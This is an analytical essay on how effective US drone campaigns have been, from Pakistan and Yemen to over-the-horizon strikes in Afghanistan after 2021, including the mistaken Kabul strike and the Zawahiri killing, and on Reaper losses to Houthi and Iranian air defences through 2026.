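Local informants faced even greater danger. Militants in Waziristan, the part of Pakistan's tribal areas where most strikes took place, abducted and killed people they accused of spying for the drones. In 2011 the journalist Zia Ur Rehman wrote for the Jamestown Foundation about one group, the Khurasan Mujahideen, that was trying to end espionage there. Outsiders can rarely know how many of its victims were informants. Militants could easily blame strangers or personal enemies for a strike when the intelligence might have come from an intercepted phone.

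Such killings can deter informants, but they can also damage the group that carries them out. Mir found in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* that leaders and ordinary members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban regularly suspected each other of working for the drone programme. They also had trouble absorbing recruits, because any newcomer might be a spy. This suspicion could help the CIA even where it had no informants.

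### Mir on Pakistan before and after 2008

Asfandyar Mir (2018) offers a broader explanation of why the campaign in Pakistan worked. In *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, he argues that success depends on two capacities of a state and its local partner, which he calls the Legibility and Speed-of-Exploitation System. Legibility is how much they know about the civilians among whom the armed group hides. This knowledge comes from the partner's population records, large-scale interception of communications, and drones watching how people normally behave. Speed of exploitation is how quickly they can process a lead and act on it before it goes stale.

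On this account, both drones and informants are necessary, because a drone is of little use with nobody to follow, as is an informant whose tip takes a month to reach someone who can act on it.

Mir studied Waziristan from 2004 to 2014, using interviews and other fieldwork in Pakistan and the United States together with data on strikes and militant violence. *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* compares two periods:

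| | 2004–2007 | 2008–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| American capabilities | weak legibility and slow exploitation | large improvements in both |
| Al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban | built up their operations, gained bases, recruited widely and made local alliances | lost bases and operational capability, suffered many desertions and became politically divided |

In a related paper, Mir and Dylan Moore found that violence by the two groups in Waziristan fell substantially during the drone programme. Besides removing leaders, the strikes caused fear that crippled routine movement and communication, including for many people who were never near a strike.

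Technology was only part of the reason for the improvement in 2008. Pakistan's intelligence services secretly gave the CIA extensive help against both groups, including help finding the people the strikes killed. They did so even though the two countries were deeply divided over Afghanistan and Pakistan's Foreign Ministry publicly rejected the strikes. Armed drones were also flying from nearby bases, and their operators had wide authority to attack. Pakistan is therefore a poor example of remote warfare replacing a local presence.

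Mir contrasts this with Yemen. His interviews and a leaked government document suggest that until 2013 the United States lacked sustained surveillance there, had a weak partner, and worked under strict rules. The document may well be the same 2013 study, in which case the two accounts aren't fully independent.

Mir's comparison over time is persuasive, but so much changed in 2008 that the effect of better intelligence is hard to isolate. The United States got better at finding people, carried out many more strikes and relaxed the rules for them. Pakistan's army later launched ground operations, which Mir credits with consolidating the gains. The evidence therefore supports the combination better than it supports any single part, and a campaign with as many missiles but worse information might have done some of the same damage. The comparison with Yemen helps only a little, because the United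 States carried out fewer strikes there as well as having poorer intelligence.

### What al-Qaeda's letters reveal

Bryce Loidolt's *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) uses al-Qaeda's own correspondence to test the effects of the drone campaign. The commandos who killed bin Laden in May 2011 also took the files in his house, and the CIA later released some 470,000 of them. Loidolt searched a collection of over 25,000 documents for leaders' names and for words such as "drones" and "targeting". This left him with more than 400 documents in Arabic, including just over 250 letters to, from or between senior leaders.

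He looked for signs that the group couldn't replace its dead with people of similar ability. He gave the most weight to letters that explicitly blamed the drones. When a letter mentioned a problem without giving the cause, he tried to rule out other explanations.

For several years al-Qaeda coped fairly well with losing key members. When a strike in January 2008 killed Abu Layth al-Libi, who helped run its operations in Afghanistan, al-Qaeda had a clear plan to replace him. An explosives expert who died that July had already trained others to teach his skills.

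The branch that planned attacks in the West struggled sooner. Its new head in 2008, Abu Saleh al-Somali, called himself "not competent", and bin Laden came to agree. In April 2009 Abu Saleh complained that he lacked the people for a complete organisation. When bin Laden asked for a replacement, the senior leader Attiya Abd al-Rahman replied that strikes had killed the suitable candidates and the remaining one was flawed. Abu Saleh died in December 2009, and his successors also did badly.

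By 2010 the shortage had spread to commanders in Afghanistan and Pakistan and to the people who arranged travel. Attiya couldn't move bin Laden's son Hamzah out of Waziristan on schedule because strikes had killed three men involved in the arrangements. In one letter he listed ten dead and named no replacements. He wrote to bin Laden that November of "a severe deficiency in cadres", though that month he named 14 people who might be fit to lead in future.

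Loidolt concludes that the strikes eventually killed al-Qaeda's people faster than it could train replacements. He also finds that they led the group to cut back its communications and other activities and to flee the tribal areas. These effects were incomplete and took years of sustained pressure to appear.

The letters are unusually good evidence because the writers didn't expect outsiders to read them, but they still had reasons to distort the truth. A manager whose plots had failed might blame drones rather than his own planning, and subordinates might exaggerate their losses to get more help. Loidolt therefore compares different writers and tracks how each person's account changed over time. Attiya, for example, had played down the losses in early 2008. The collection can't show what happened after May 2011, or how drones affected al-Qaeda's branches in other countries.

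Al-Qaeda might also have adapted better. Its leaders knew about the surveillance and wrote security rules, including a 2010 manual on countering "spy planes". Loidolt's *Lethal Targeting and Adaptation Failure in Terrorist Groups* (2024) argues that lower-ranking members resisted these rules and the leaders couldn't make them obey, because a decentralised group with little money struggled to supervise or discipline them. If that is right, part of the campaign's success came from al-Qaeda's organisational weaknesses, and the same drones would do less damage to a more disciplined group.

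### Evidence for smaller effects

Mitt Regan, a Georgetown law professor who reviewed the research on targeted killing, is more sceptical. In the evidence he reviewed, strikes reduced local terrorist attacks for up to four weeks, and for longer only if further strikes followed. He also finds that killing al-Qaeda's leaders neither caused the group to decline nor reduced the number of attacks it carried out worldwide.

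The letters Loidolt uses describe the central leadership in Pakistan, whereas Regan's worldwide total includes attacks by people those leaders barely controlled. This makes the findings less contradictory, since the leadership could lose its best planners while branches elsewhere kept attacking. The four-week effect also fits Loidolt's emphasis on sustained pressure.

If strikes have to be kept up to remain effective, the attacker must keep finding new leads and keep its airfields and the host's permission. The 55-day pause after Pakistan's anger in late 2011 lasted about twice as long as the effect Regan describes.

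Regan doesn't find support for the claim that resentment of drone strikes brings armed groups more recruits, though critics often argue that killing civilians creates more militants than the strikes remove. He does find that strikes generally cause resentment of the United States where they happen, and that the Americans struggled to meet their own standard of near certainty that no civilians would die. Mir didn't find a tangible increase in local recruitment in Pakistan either, though he relied partly on interviews with surviving mid-level members, who could only speak about what they had seen. Mir concludes that the case for protecting civilians has to rest on morality.

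The Pakistani results depended on secret help from a capable state, large numbers of drones at nearby bases, and years of accumulated knowledge about one region. After the Americans had left Afghanistan, Loidolt wrote in War on the Rocks that even these middling results would be difficult, if not impossible, to repeat there.

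## Afghanistan after the 2021 withdrawal

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan is the closest thing to a test of how much drones depend on a nearby presence. After August 2021 the United States still flew Reapers over the country with distant crews, but it had lost its Afghan airfields, the government that had let it use them, and most of the people who had told it whom to look for. The test is imperfect because the United States was also turning its attention to China and might have sent fewer aircraft even if it had kept a good base.

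The Pentagon began the new mission, Operation Enduring Sentinel, in October 2021. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Lead Inspector General for Operation Enduring Sentinel*, its purpose was to carry out over-the-horizon operations against threats from Afghanistan and to work with Central and South Asian governments against terrorism.

### The route from the Gulf

In February 2022 the nearest American base was Al Udeid in Qatar, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Iran lies between Qatar and Afghanistan, so drones had to fly around it and approach from the south through Pakistan. Everstine reported in Aviation Week that all American aircraft would depend on this "boulevard" of Pakistani airspace.

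Estimates of the time this took vary a lot. One set comes from *U.S. Over-the-Horizon Capability for Afghanistan* by Venable (2021), a retired Air Force officer, and the other from General Michael Kurilla, who took over US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, in 2022.

| Estimate | Hours each way | Hours over Afghanistan | Share of flight in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venable, from the UAE to central Afghanistan | 4 | at least 8 | at most 50% |
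| Venable, from Qatar to northern Afghanistan | 6 | at least 8 | at most 60% |
| Kurilla, February 2022 | 10 | 10 | 67% |
| Kurilla, March 2023 | not given | not given | 80% |

Venable's times look optimistic. He allows five hours from Qatar to central Afghanistan, but the route around Iran to Kabul is roughly 2,300 km, which takes a little over six hours at the Reaper's published cruising speed and ten hours at 230 km/h. Five hours is closer to the time needed to fly straight across Iran.

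Kurilla's example in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Lieutenant General Michael E. Kurilla* (2022) was an extended-range Reaper that can fly for 30 hours, which leaves ten over the target if the journey takes ten each way. He said that keeping one drone overhead would take "two and a half" Reapers, but that is the number of flights needed each day. It would take at least three aircraft, or four if each spends ten hours on the ground between flights, as in the earlier calculation of time on station.

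One drone overhead was also far less coverage than he was used to. During the war he sometimes had up to 12 sensors on a single target, to follow people who came and went and watch every approach for civilians before a strike. If each sensor needed its own Reaper from the Gulf, 12 sensors would take 48 aircraft. Some of the 12 were probably on other kinds of aircraft, so 48 is only a rough guide, but it explains why Kurilla called the work "resource-intensive".

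A year later he told senators that the drones were spending 80% of their flight time in transit, Defense Daily reported. On a 30-hour flight, that would leave six hours over Afghanistan instead of ten. The distance hadn't changed, so either the drones were making shorter flights or one of his two figures was imprecise. The following month a spokesman for his command said that its aircraft were spending more time over Afghanistan than in August 2021. Both statements could be true if the command was sending more flights.

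Faster weapons could make up for some of the distance. Venable estimated that a cruise missile from the Gulf would take about an hour to reach central Afghanistan and a carrier's fighters about an hour and a half. But a missile can't circle while its operators check who is in a house, and the fighters would need aerial refueling to stay overhead. U.S. forces would still need a way to find the target and watch it until the missile or fighters arrived.

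Pakistan could also close the route at any time. At Kurilla's hearing, Senator Angus King said that the United States had been able to use it for surveillance but hadn't yet carried out a strike, and that nobody knew how a strike would affect relations with Pakistan or the Taliban. Senator Tom Cotton called the policy "over the rainbow". The United States had looked for bases closer to Afghanistan and had even approached Russia about using its bases in Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan, according to Sarah Kreps and Paul Lushenko's Brookings essay *US faces immense obstacles to continued drone war in Afghanistan*. By February 2022, the United States still had no agreement with any country.

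### The strike of August 29, 2021

The best-documented strike of this kind took place on August 27, 2021, just before the withdrawal ended. The day before, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. A Reaper from the Gulf struck a man in Nangarhar province whom the military described as an ISIS-K planner. General Frank McKenzie, Kurilla's predecessor, called the strike a success, but the Pentagon said it wouldn't review it, so the only support for his claim is the military's own account.

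Over the following days American commanders expected another attack on the airport. In the 36 hours before the Kabul strike they received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, mostly from intercepted signals and some from human sources. According to several, the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Afghanistan. Other intelligence pointed to a compound in Kabul where ISIS-K was supposedly planning attacks. A strike cell in Qatar, the team that chose and attacked targets, used as many as six Reapers to watch the compound.

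McKenzie gave the times below at a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). The interpretations come from him and from the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, whose findings Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in November 2021.

| Time | What the drones filmed | What the Americans took it to mean, or found out later |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A white Corolla arrives at the suspect compound. Two men get out and take a bag from a third. | It was a computer bag, and the attackers on August 26 had used one. |
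| 9:05–9:35 | The car picks up another man with a bag and drives to a second compound. | This compound contained the office of an aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International. |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs. | At about this time a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. |
| 2:00–3:47 | After a stop elsewhere, the car returns to the aid office and men load the boot. | The strike cell thought they were loading explosives. |
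| 4:51 | Having dropped off its passengers, the car backs into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport. A man walks up to it. | It hadn't been this close to the airport all day. The cell thought the man was an accomplice. |
| 4:53 | A Hellfire hits the car, followed by a large fireball. | The cell took this as proof of explosives. The most likely cause was a propane tank. |

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the aid organisation. One official later told investigators that the "careful" and "gingerly" way Ahmadi loaded the car had counted against him. He was handling water, which the *New York Times* found was typical of his working day, as Airwars (2023) recounts in its review of the declassified investigation.

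The strike cell fired when it did partly to protect civilians. The car was stationary, and the missile's fuse was set to burst inside it. The cell believed only two men were present, but the courtyard belonged to a home, and trees and an overhang blocked much of the view. The missile killed Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin Naser and five other children. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, gives their names and ages. The youngest, Hayat, was two. Ahmadi's son Zamir was 20, so the official count is three men and seven children.

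Said, the Pentagon investigator, found that a careful viewer could see evidence of a child in the video two minutes before the missile launch, about when the car pulled in. The support teams operating the drones could pass context to the strike cell only through a secure chat. He concluded that nobody had broken the law. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he blamed an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

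The military suspected within hours that it had killed civilians but took more than two weeks to admit its mistake. One witness heard about possible civilian deaths some 20 minutes after the strike, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Central Command said publicly that day that it was assessing possible casualties but had "no indications" of any. On September 1 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called it a "righteous strike". McKenzie acknowledged on September 17 that the strike was a mistake, after an investigation that drew in part on the *Times*'s reporting. By then the Americans had no one in Kabul and weren't sure how to reach the family to pay compensation.

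### Lost sources, haste or expectation

The withdrawal may help explain this, though perhaps not all of it. US forces still held the airport, but McKenzie said that neither they nor any local proxies were working outside it to help with the strike, and Said confirmed that ground intelligence wasn't available. Two weeks earlier, Afghanistan still had a government whose police could have stopped the car, and a local informant might have known that the second compound belonged to an aid organisation.

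The military's own explanation is haste. McKenzie insisted that the strike wasn't rushed, because the cell had followed the car for eight hours, but he also said it had no time to learn its target's normal pattern of life. Both claims can be true, because eight hours is a long time to follow a car but too short to learn much about an unknown man. The Americans chose Ahmadi because of where his car went, whereas they had kept a file on Objective Rhodes for more than three years before killing him in Yemen and had matched his voice on the morning of the strike.

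The third explanation is confirmation bias. Said found that it led analysts to see whatever Ahmadi did as suspicious once the car had stopped at the suspect compound.

Analysts' expectations can greatly change what they conclude from the same video, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a Corolla seen at the compound carries a bomb, so the odds are 1 to 9. The analysts then see a bag changing hands, men moving jugs and someone loading the boot carefully. If each of these is twice as likely when the car carries a bomb as when it doesn't, the odds rise to 8 to 9, or 47%. If analysts who expect a bomber treat each as five times as likely, the odds rise to 125 to 9, or 93%. If someone had told them that aid workers loaded water there every day, the jugs and the loading should have barely changed the odds.

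The starting figure may have been wrong too. In September, McKenzie said that the first compound was "very definitely associated with ISIS-K" and that militants fired rockets from it the next day, though he later said they fired from "near" it. In November, Said suggested that the general intelligence had been sound but was wrongly connected to "that house and that car".

The US-led coalition made the same kind of error where it had allies fighting on the ground. Airwars describes a strike in Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016 that killed at least seven civilians after the coalition had watched the building for six hours and wrongly decided that people there were carrying weapons. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, a "heavy object" that someone seemed to be dragging turned out to be a child. So the loss of ground sources can't fully explain why analysts misread video.

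The most direct evidence points to expectation as a cause of the mistake, and the threat to the airport gave the cell a reason to act on that expectation quickly. Without people on the ground, the cell lacked its best chance of correcting the mistake during those eight hours. This explanation fits fairly well with Said's three recommendations, which were a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better information-sharing, and better checks for civilians.

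The strike's implications for the policy are also disputed. Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021) records the Pentagon describing it as a successful "over-the-horizon airstrike". After admitting the error, McKenzie rejected any parallel with future over-the-horizon strikes, which he said would allow more time and probably require more than the "reasonable certainty" needed in self-defence. Said likewise warned against generalising from such an unusual case, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that Said's own account raises questions about the methods of the whole programme. McKenzie's point about time is reasonable, but more hours of video wouldn't necessarily have shown what was in the jugs.

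### The killing of Ayman al-Zawahiri

The next known American strike in Afghanistan, 11 months later, went much better. On July 31, 2022, a drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's leader since bin Laden's death, at a house in Kabul.

Most of the public account of the strike comes from a senior official who briefed reporters the next day. American intelligence had known for several years about a network that supported Zawahiri. In 2022 it learned that his wife, his daughter and her children had moved to a house in Kabul, and it later identified him there too. The official said several independent sources contributed to the identification. Nobody saw him leave the house after he arrived, but he often spent time on its balcony.

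Analysts spent the following months studying Zawahiri's habits, who else lived in the house, and how it was built, to see whether a missile could kill him without bringing the house down on his family. On July 1 President Biden examined a model of the house, and on July 25 he approved the strike. Six days later, at 6:18 in the morning, the drone fired two Hellfires at Zawahiri on the balcony. American officials said nobody else died.

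This was an unusually favourable target for a drone that had to fly a long way to reach it. A man who keeps returning to the same balcony can be found again after a gap in surveillance, so a few hours of watching a day may be enough if they are the right hours. Following Ahmadi's car, by contrast, took up to six Reapers and a full working day, and losing sight of it would have meant starting again. The Americans also knew exactly whom they were looking for on the balcony.

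US officials haven't disclosed who or what led them to the house. Their account is consistent with an informant, an intercepted call, a tip from another intelligence service, or some combination. The White House said that no American personnel were on the ground in Kabul, but the Associated Press quoted an intelligence official as saying that a CIA "ground team" had helped to confirm the death. Both could be true if the team consisted of Afghans working for the agency, in which case the operation still relied partly on people on the ground.

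The launch site is also secret. A drone from the Gulf would normally have crossed Pakistan, and that August the Taliban's defence minister accused Pakistan of letting American drones through its airspace, which Pakistan denied. A drone could have come from the north if a Central Asian government had secretly agreed to help. Without knowing the route, outsiders can't tell whether the strike shows that Gulf bases are good enough.

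The withdrawal may have helped the Americans, since Zawahiri might not have risked living in Kabul under the old government. Critics see his willingness to live there as a sign of how badly the withdrawal went. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General noted that a senior Taliban official owned the house, which cast doubt on the Taliban's promise to keep terrorists from using the country.

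### One strike in a year and a half

As of March 2023, the Zawahiri strike was still the only one since the withdrawal. Kurilla told senators that the military had also carried out two "non-kinetic" missions in Afghanistan, which involved no attack, but he would not describe them in public.

The Biden administration thought the method had been shown to work. *How effective are US 'Over-the-Horizon capabilities' in Afghanistan?* (Schogol, 2023) quotes John Kirby, by then a White House spokesman, as saying that the United States could monitor Afghanistan and strike there without a presence, and that its ability to do so had improved. The strongest evidence for this is the killing of Zawahiri, the most wanted man in al-Qaeda, whom the United States found in a hostile capital after a two-decade hunt and killed without, by its own account, harming his family.

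Kirby's other example was much weaker. The Taliban had just killed the ISIS-K leader thought to be behind the airport bombing, and Kirby said this too proved that the United States didn't need "boots on the ground". But he also said the Americans had taken no part in the operation and shared no intelligence about the man. Jonathan Schroden, an Afghanistan specialist at the research organisation CNA, thought some improvement was likely but knew of no public data that showed it.

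The successful strike on Zawahiri is little evidence that the method is reliable, because a method that fails half the time still has an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The Americans had also begun learning about his network years earlier, when they still had bases and partners in Afghanistan. Finding someone who rose to importance after they left would be a harder test.

The low number of strikes is also weak evidence for the critics, because Washington may have held back for lack of targets it considered worth killing or to avoid upsetting Pakistan. The testimony about intelligence is stronger evidence. A government report in May 2022 stated that the military's ability to track threats in Afghanistan had become "significantly reduced", according to Stars and Stripes (2022), when ISIS-K had an estimated 2,000 members there. Ten months later Kurilla told the Senate that his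 command could see the "broad contours" of attack planning but lacked the detail for a complete picture. He blamed the loss of collection, analysts and surveillance aircraft. At his nomination hearing he had also said that the United States needed to rebuild the human intelligence it lost in the withdrawal.

Kurilla had a reason to stress the gap because he was asking for new surveillance aircraft. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Lead Inspector General for Operation Enduring Sentinel* (2023) reports the same shortage of detail, but it cites Kurilla, so it isn't independent confirmation. His description is still plausible because it matches what the Americans had lost. General Charles Brown, then head of the Air Force, had expected the loss of detail in September 2021, when he said that surveillance would have to shift from monitoring individuals towards a broader search for signs of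 an attack. Such a search may provide enough information to issue a warning, but not to strike a particular person.

### The request for Bagram

Operation Enduring Sentinel was still running at the end of 2025, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Operation Enduring Sentinel and Other U.S. Government Activities Related to Afghanistan* (2026). In September 2025 President Trump said that the United States was trying to regain Bagram, the large airfield north of Kabul that had been the centre of its war effort, and threatened that "bad things" would happen if Afghanistan refused. The Taliban refused, and in October Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined other countries in opposing foreign military bases in Afghanistan.

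Trump's stated reason for the request was that Bagram is close to where China makes nuclear weapons, so it wasn't an admission that over-the-horizon counterterrorism had failed. Regaining Bagram would still have solved the transit problem. A Reaper from there could reach Kabul in about ten minutes and spend nearly all of a 30-hour flight over the city, so two aircraft could maintain the orbit that requires four in Kurilla's Gulf example. But unless the Taliban changed their minds, the United States would have had to seize the airfield and defend and supply a garrison in a landlocked country, with Pakistan still controlling the air route from the Gulf.

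## What happens when the other side can shoot back

Drones from the Gulf had a long flight to Afghanistan, but the Taliban had no reliable way to shoot them down. Militaries call such airspace permissive. The early drone campaigns depended on it, though people rarely listed it alongside runways and satellite links as something a drone needs.

The airspace was permissive for different reasons in different places. Al-Qaeda, the Taliban and al-Shabaab lacked the radar and missiles to hit an aircraft several miles up. Pakistan had an air force, but it kept its aircraft out of the drones' way. Consent therefore mattered militarily as well as legally, because a government that agreed to the flights or tolerated them didn't shoot at the drones.

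### Why a Reaper is easy to hit

The Reaper is slow, reflects radar strongly, and often flies at low altitude. Long surveillance flights add to the risk. If a missile battery can hit anything within 40 km, a fighter flying straight over it at 900 km/h is in range for just over five minutes, and a Reaper at 370 km/h for 13. But a Reaper that stays in range for ten hours to watch a target is exposed for more than 100 times as long as the fighter.

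According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*, the Air Force had considered phasing out the Reaper because it was too slow and too visible to air defences like China's. The aircraft first ran into trouble against a much poorer opponent than China.

### The Houthis

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control much of Yemen. In 2012 American crews could follow a vehicle there for hours before attacking it. In May 2024, *Another MQ-9 Reaper drone goes down in Yemen* (Gambrell, 2024) reported what was possibly the third Reaper lost there in a month.

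The total is uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts it at over a dozen since late 2023, and The Washington Times (2026) puts it at 17. *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) counts more than 20 in 2024 and 2025, but DeCamp writes for Antiwar.com, which campaigns against American wars. About 20 is a reasonable figure, though towards the high end.

At least seven of the Reaper losses came between March 15 and April 23, 2025, according to The EurAsian Times' *MVP of Iran War* (2026). The United States was bombing the Houthis heavily at the time, but even a large air campaign didn't make the sky safe for the drones.

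Part of the explanation is the kind of missile the Houthis used. Radar sends out pulses that a receiver on the aircraft can detect, which gives the crew some warning. An infrared sensor detects the aircraft's heat and emits nothing for that receiver to pick up. Current and former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these passive systems were particularly effective against Reapers. They threatened faster aircraft too, but a fighter can at least try to evade a missile by turning hard and accelerating. Two F-16 pilots won Silver Stars for evading Houthi missiles.

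Yemen was no further from American airfields in 2024 than it had been in 2012, so the loss-of-strength gradient can't explain the change.

### The count in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. CBS News reported on March 9 that the Americans had lost 11 Reapers. By April 19 the total was at least 24, according to QOSHE's *Why Has America Lost So Many MQ-9 Reaper Drones Against Iran?* (2026). In May, Stars and Stripes (2026) described a congressional tally that gave the same number of Reapers among 42 aircraft of all types lost or damaged.

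On July 8, ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026) reported a US official's statement that Iran had shot down 30 Reaper drones. On August 13, three officials put the losses at 45 or more. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed 45 on October 5, but it took that number from the August news report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

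Iran claims more. In early November it said it had shot down its 55th Reaper, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Iran bắn nổ UAV 30 triệu USD của Mỹ ở Hormuz*, and the US military had not commented. Iranian media reported another on November 21. Iran has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the American figure is a minimum and was three months old by then.

The Americans lost Reapers fastest at the start, at slightly more than one a day until March 9. Over the next six weeks, which included the start of a ceasefire, they lost about one every three days. The Pentagon inspector general counted 30 Reapers lost up to June 30, so if that figure and the August one are both right, the rate from July to mid-August was again about one every three days. Months of bombing had evidently not removed the threat. Defense Magazine's *The U.S. Air Force Pushes to Replace the MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) notes that the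 losses came even though people assumed that American and Israeli forces controlled Iran's airspace.

At the height of the war, the Americans reportedly kept about a dozen orbits over Iran. Twelve orbits for the 39 days before the ceasefire of April 7 equal 468 days of continuous coverage by a single orbit, so 24 lost aircraft work out to roughly one every 19 or 20 days per orbit. For the drone in the earlier example, based 450 km away, that is one loss in about 27 flights. The true rate over Iran could be higher, since a dozen orbits was the peak, or lower, since some of the 24 were not shot down there.

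The military had about 185 Reapers before the war, so the 45 lost equal roughly a quarter of that fleet. The Marines owned 20 of the 185 and lost none. If all 45 belonged to the Air Force, it lost 27% of its 165. But some may have belonged to intelligence agencies, whose drones aren't included in the 185.

### Shot down, crashed or hit on the ground

Nobody has published a full breakdown of the 45.

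| Cause | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fire | A US official said in July that Iran had shot down 30. | How many more it shot down by August |
| Failed data link | A US official said in August that some Reapers crashed this way. | How many, and why the links failed |
| Attack on a base | An Iranian ballistic missile destroyed one in its hangar in Jordan. Other strikes reportedly hit Reapers at Gulf bases. | How many |
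| Friendly fire | Someone shot one down by mistake over Qatar. | Who did it, and whether it happened again |

The figures also don't fit together well. The inspector general's 30 includes Reapers lost for any reason by the end of June. If Iran had shot down 30 by early July, almost none of those losses could have had other causes, yet the missile hit the hangar in Jordan in the first weeks of the war. The July official may have used "shot down" loosely, or the inspector general's count may be too low. Scripps News' *US has lost or sustained damage to 81 aircraft* calls the Pentagon's reporting of losses vague and notes that the inspector general took some numbers from earlier congressional tallies.

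Most of the Reapers were probably shot down. The EurAsian Times says most of the first 24 probably were, and the officials who spoke in July and August treated enemy fire as the main cause. But not all 45 losses should be credited to Iranian air defences.

### Attacks on the bases

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* reports the strike on the hangar, based on its authors' interviews. Iran also destroyed an Italian Reaper at Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *MQ-9 Reaper détruits par l'Iran* (2026). Altitude, sensors and a skilled pilot in Nevada can't protect a drone in a hangar.

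Other aircraft were also damaged on the ground. The Congressional Research Service lists damage to five refuelling tankers and an E-3 radar plane at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia in March, and to eight F-15s and an A-10 at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan in September. These make up 15 of the 81 aircraft on its October list, although the F-15s soon returned to service.

The New Republic's *Pentagon Watchdog Reveals Devastating U.S. Losses in Iran War* reports that Iranian attacks also damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings on American bases in the first four months. Iranian strikes had killed seven American soldiers by March 10, six of them at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and one at Prince Sultan. No public record shows whether any of them worked with drones, but the maintainers, fuel and runways that the Reapers relied on were within reach of the same weapons.

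Remote operation protected the mission crew much better than it protected the force as a whole. In Afghanistan, aircraft flew into danger from fairly safe forward bases, but in the Iran war, a missile could cross Iraq and hit a drone before it took off.

Moving the bases back would help, but each drone would spend much less of its flight on station. For the drone in the earlier example, moving the base from 450 km to 2,000 km away would raise the number of aircraft needed for a dozen orbits from 24 to 60, about half of what the Air Force had left after August. Boulding's advice to station forces forward involves the same trade-off, because a forward base is closer to where the rival is strongest.

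Central Command spread its forces around the region, "often to new basing locations", to make them less vulnerable, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). An enemy then has to find and hit more places, but each base needs supplies and guards, and possibly a new host's permission.

### The case for accepting the losses

General Kenneth Wilsbach, the head of the Air Force, drew a different conclusion from the war. He told Congress on May 20 that "perhaps the most valuable player was unmanned: the MQ-9", and that no other aircraft came close to its number of strikes. He gave no figure, and he had a reason to defend an aircraft that his service had just lost in large numbers, but there are good arguments for his view.

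Reapers were well suited to finding Iran's mobile missile launchers, which move between attacks and may be in the open only briefly. Central Command released videos of strikes on launchers driving along roads. A Reaper could fire its own missiles or mark the target with a laser for another aircraft's bomb. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said that by March 10 Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% and its one-way drone attacks by 83%. The Reapers probably contributed, but American forces had by then hit over 5,500 targets with many kinds of aircraft, and Iran may have been saving missiles.

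Missile launchers were also easier to identify than human targets. A launcher is recognizable by sight, but a man loading jugs into a Corolla could be a bomber or an aid worker. A camera on its own was therefore much more useful in Iran than it had been in Kabul.

Wilsbach's best argument is that the lost Reapers had nobody in them. When Iran shot down a crewed F-15E in April, American forces rescued both airmen, but Iranian fire damaged a rescue helicopter and the Americans had to destroy two of their own special operations transports. They also destroyed four light helicopters during rescue operations, probably in the same effort. Reapers helped with the rescue and reportedly fired on men who came within 3 km of one of the airmen. A lost Reaper requires no rescue, but if the 24 aircraft lost by April had been crewed, the United States might have had to attempt two dozen rescues or had airmen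 held prisoner in Tehran.

The losses are less of a financial problem than they seem. At $30 million to $50 million each, the 45 lost Reapers cost between $1.35 billion and $2.25 billion, while the Pentagon put the cost of the war at $33.4 billion by the end of June. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the exchange favoured the United States, but it wrote that when only about 11 had been lost.

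Replacing the aircraft is harder. General Atomics has stopped making this version of the Reaper, and the Air Force had 165 when the war began, below the stated requirement of 189. It lost 45 in five and a half months, or about eight a month. At that rate, the remaining 120 or so would last another 15 months. The Pentagon wants a successor that costs about $10 million, so that it can lose three or more for the price of one Reaper.

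### Hiding and finding

Before this war, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that people expected too much of drones, which had become part of the contest between hiding and finding in air warfare but had not ended it. Since at least the 1960s, aircraft have tried to avoid detection while looking for targets, and defenders have tried to find the aircraft while concealing their own weapons. The side that does this badly suffers heavy losses.

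They took on three common claims:

- Drones slip past air defences and so favour the attacker. Calcara and colleagues reply that missiles and electronic warfare, such as jamming, can defeat them.
- Drones are cheap and simple, so they help weak states catch up with strong ones. The reply is that they work well only with expensive supporting equipment and skilled people.
- Drones make close combat unnecessary. The reply is that troops can still hide from them.

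They tested these claims on the fighting in western Libya in 2019–2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. They concentrated on large, medium-altitude drones. The Reaper belongs to this class, so the Iran war is also a fair test of the claims.

Events in 2026 weakened the claim that drones can slip past air defences. Iran shot down Reapers even after weeks of American and Israeli bombing, and the Houthis had already done so with far fewer resources. Calcara and colleagues had also written that an outside power could rebalance a drone war by giving its local ally air defences and trained people. If the Houthis' missiles came from Iran, as seems likely, Yemen is a good example.

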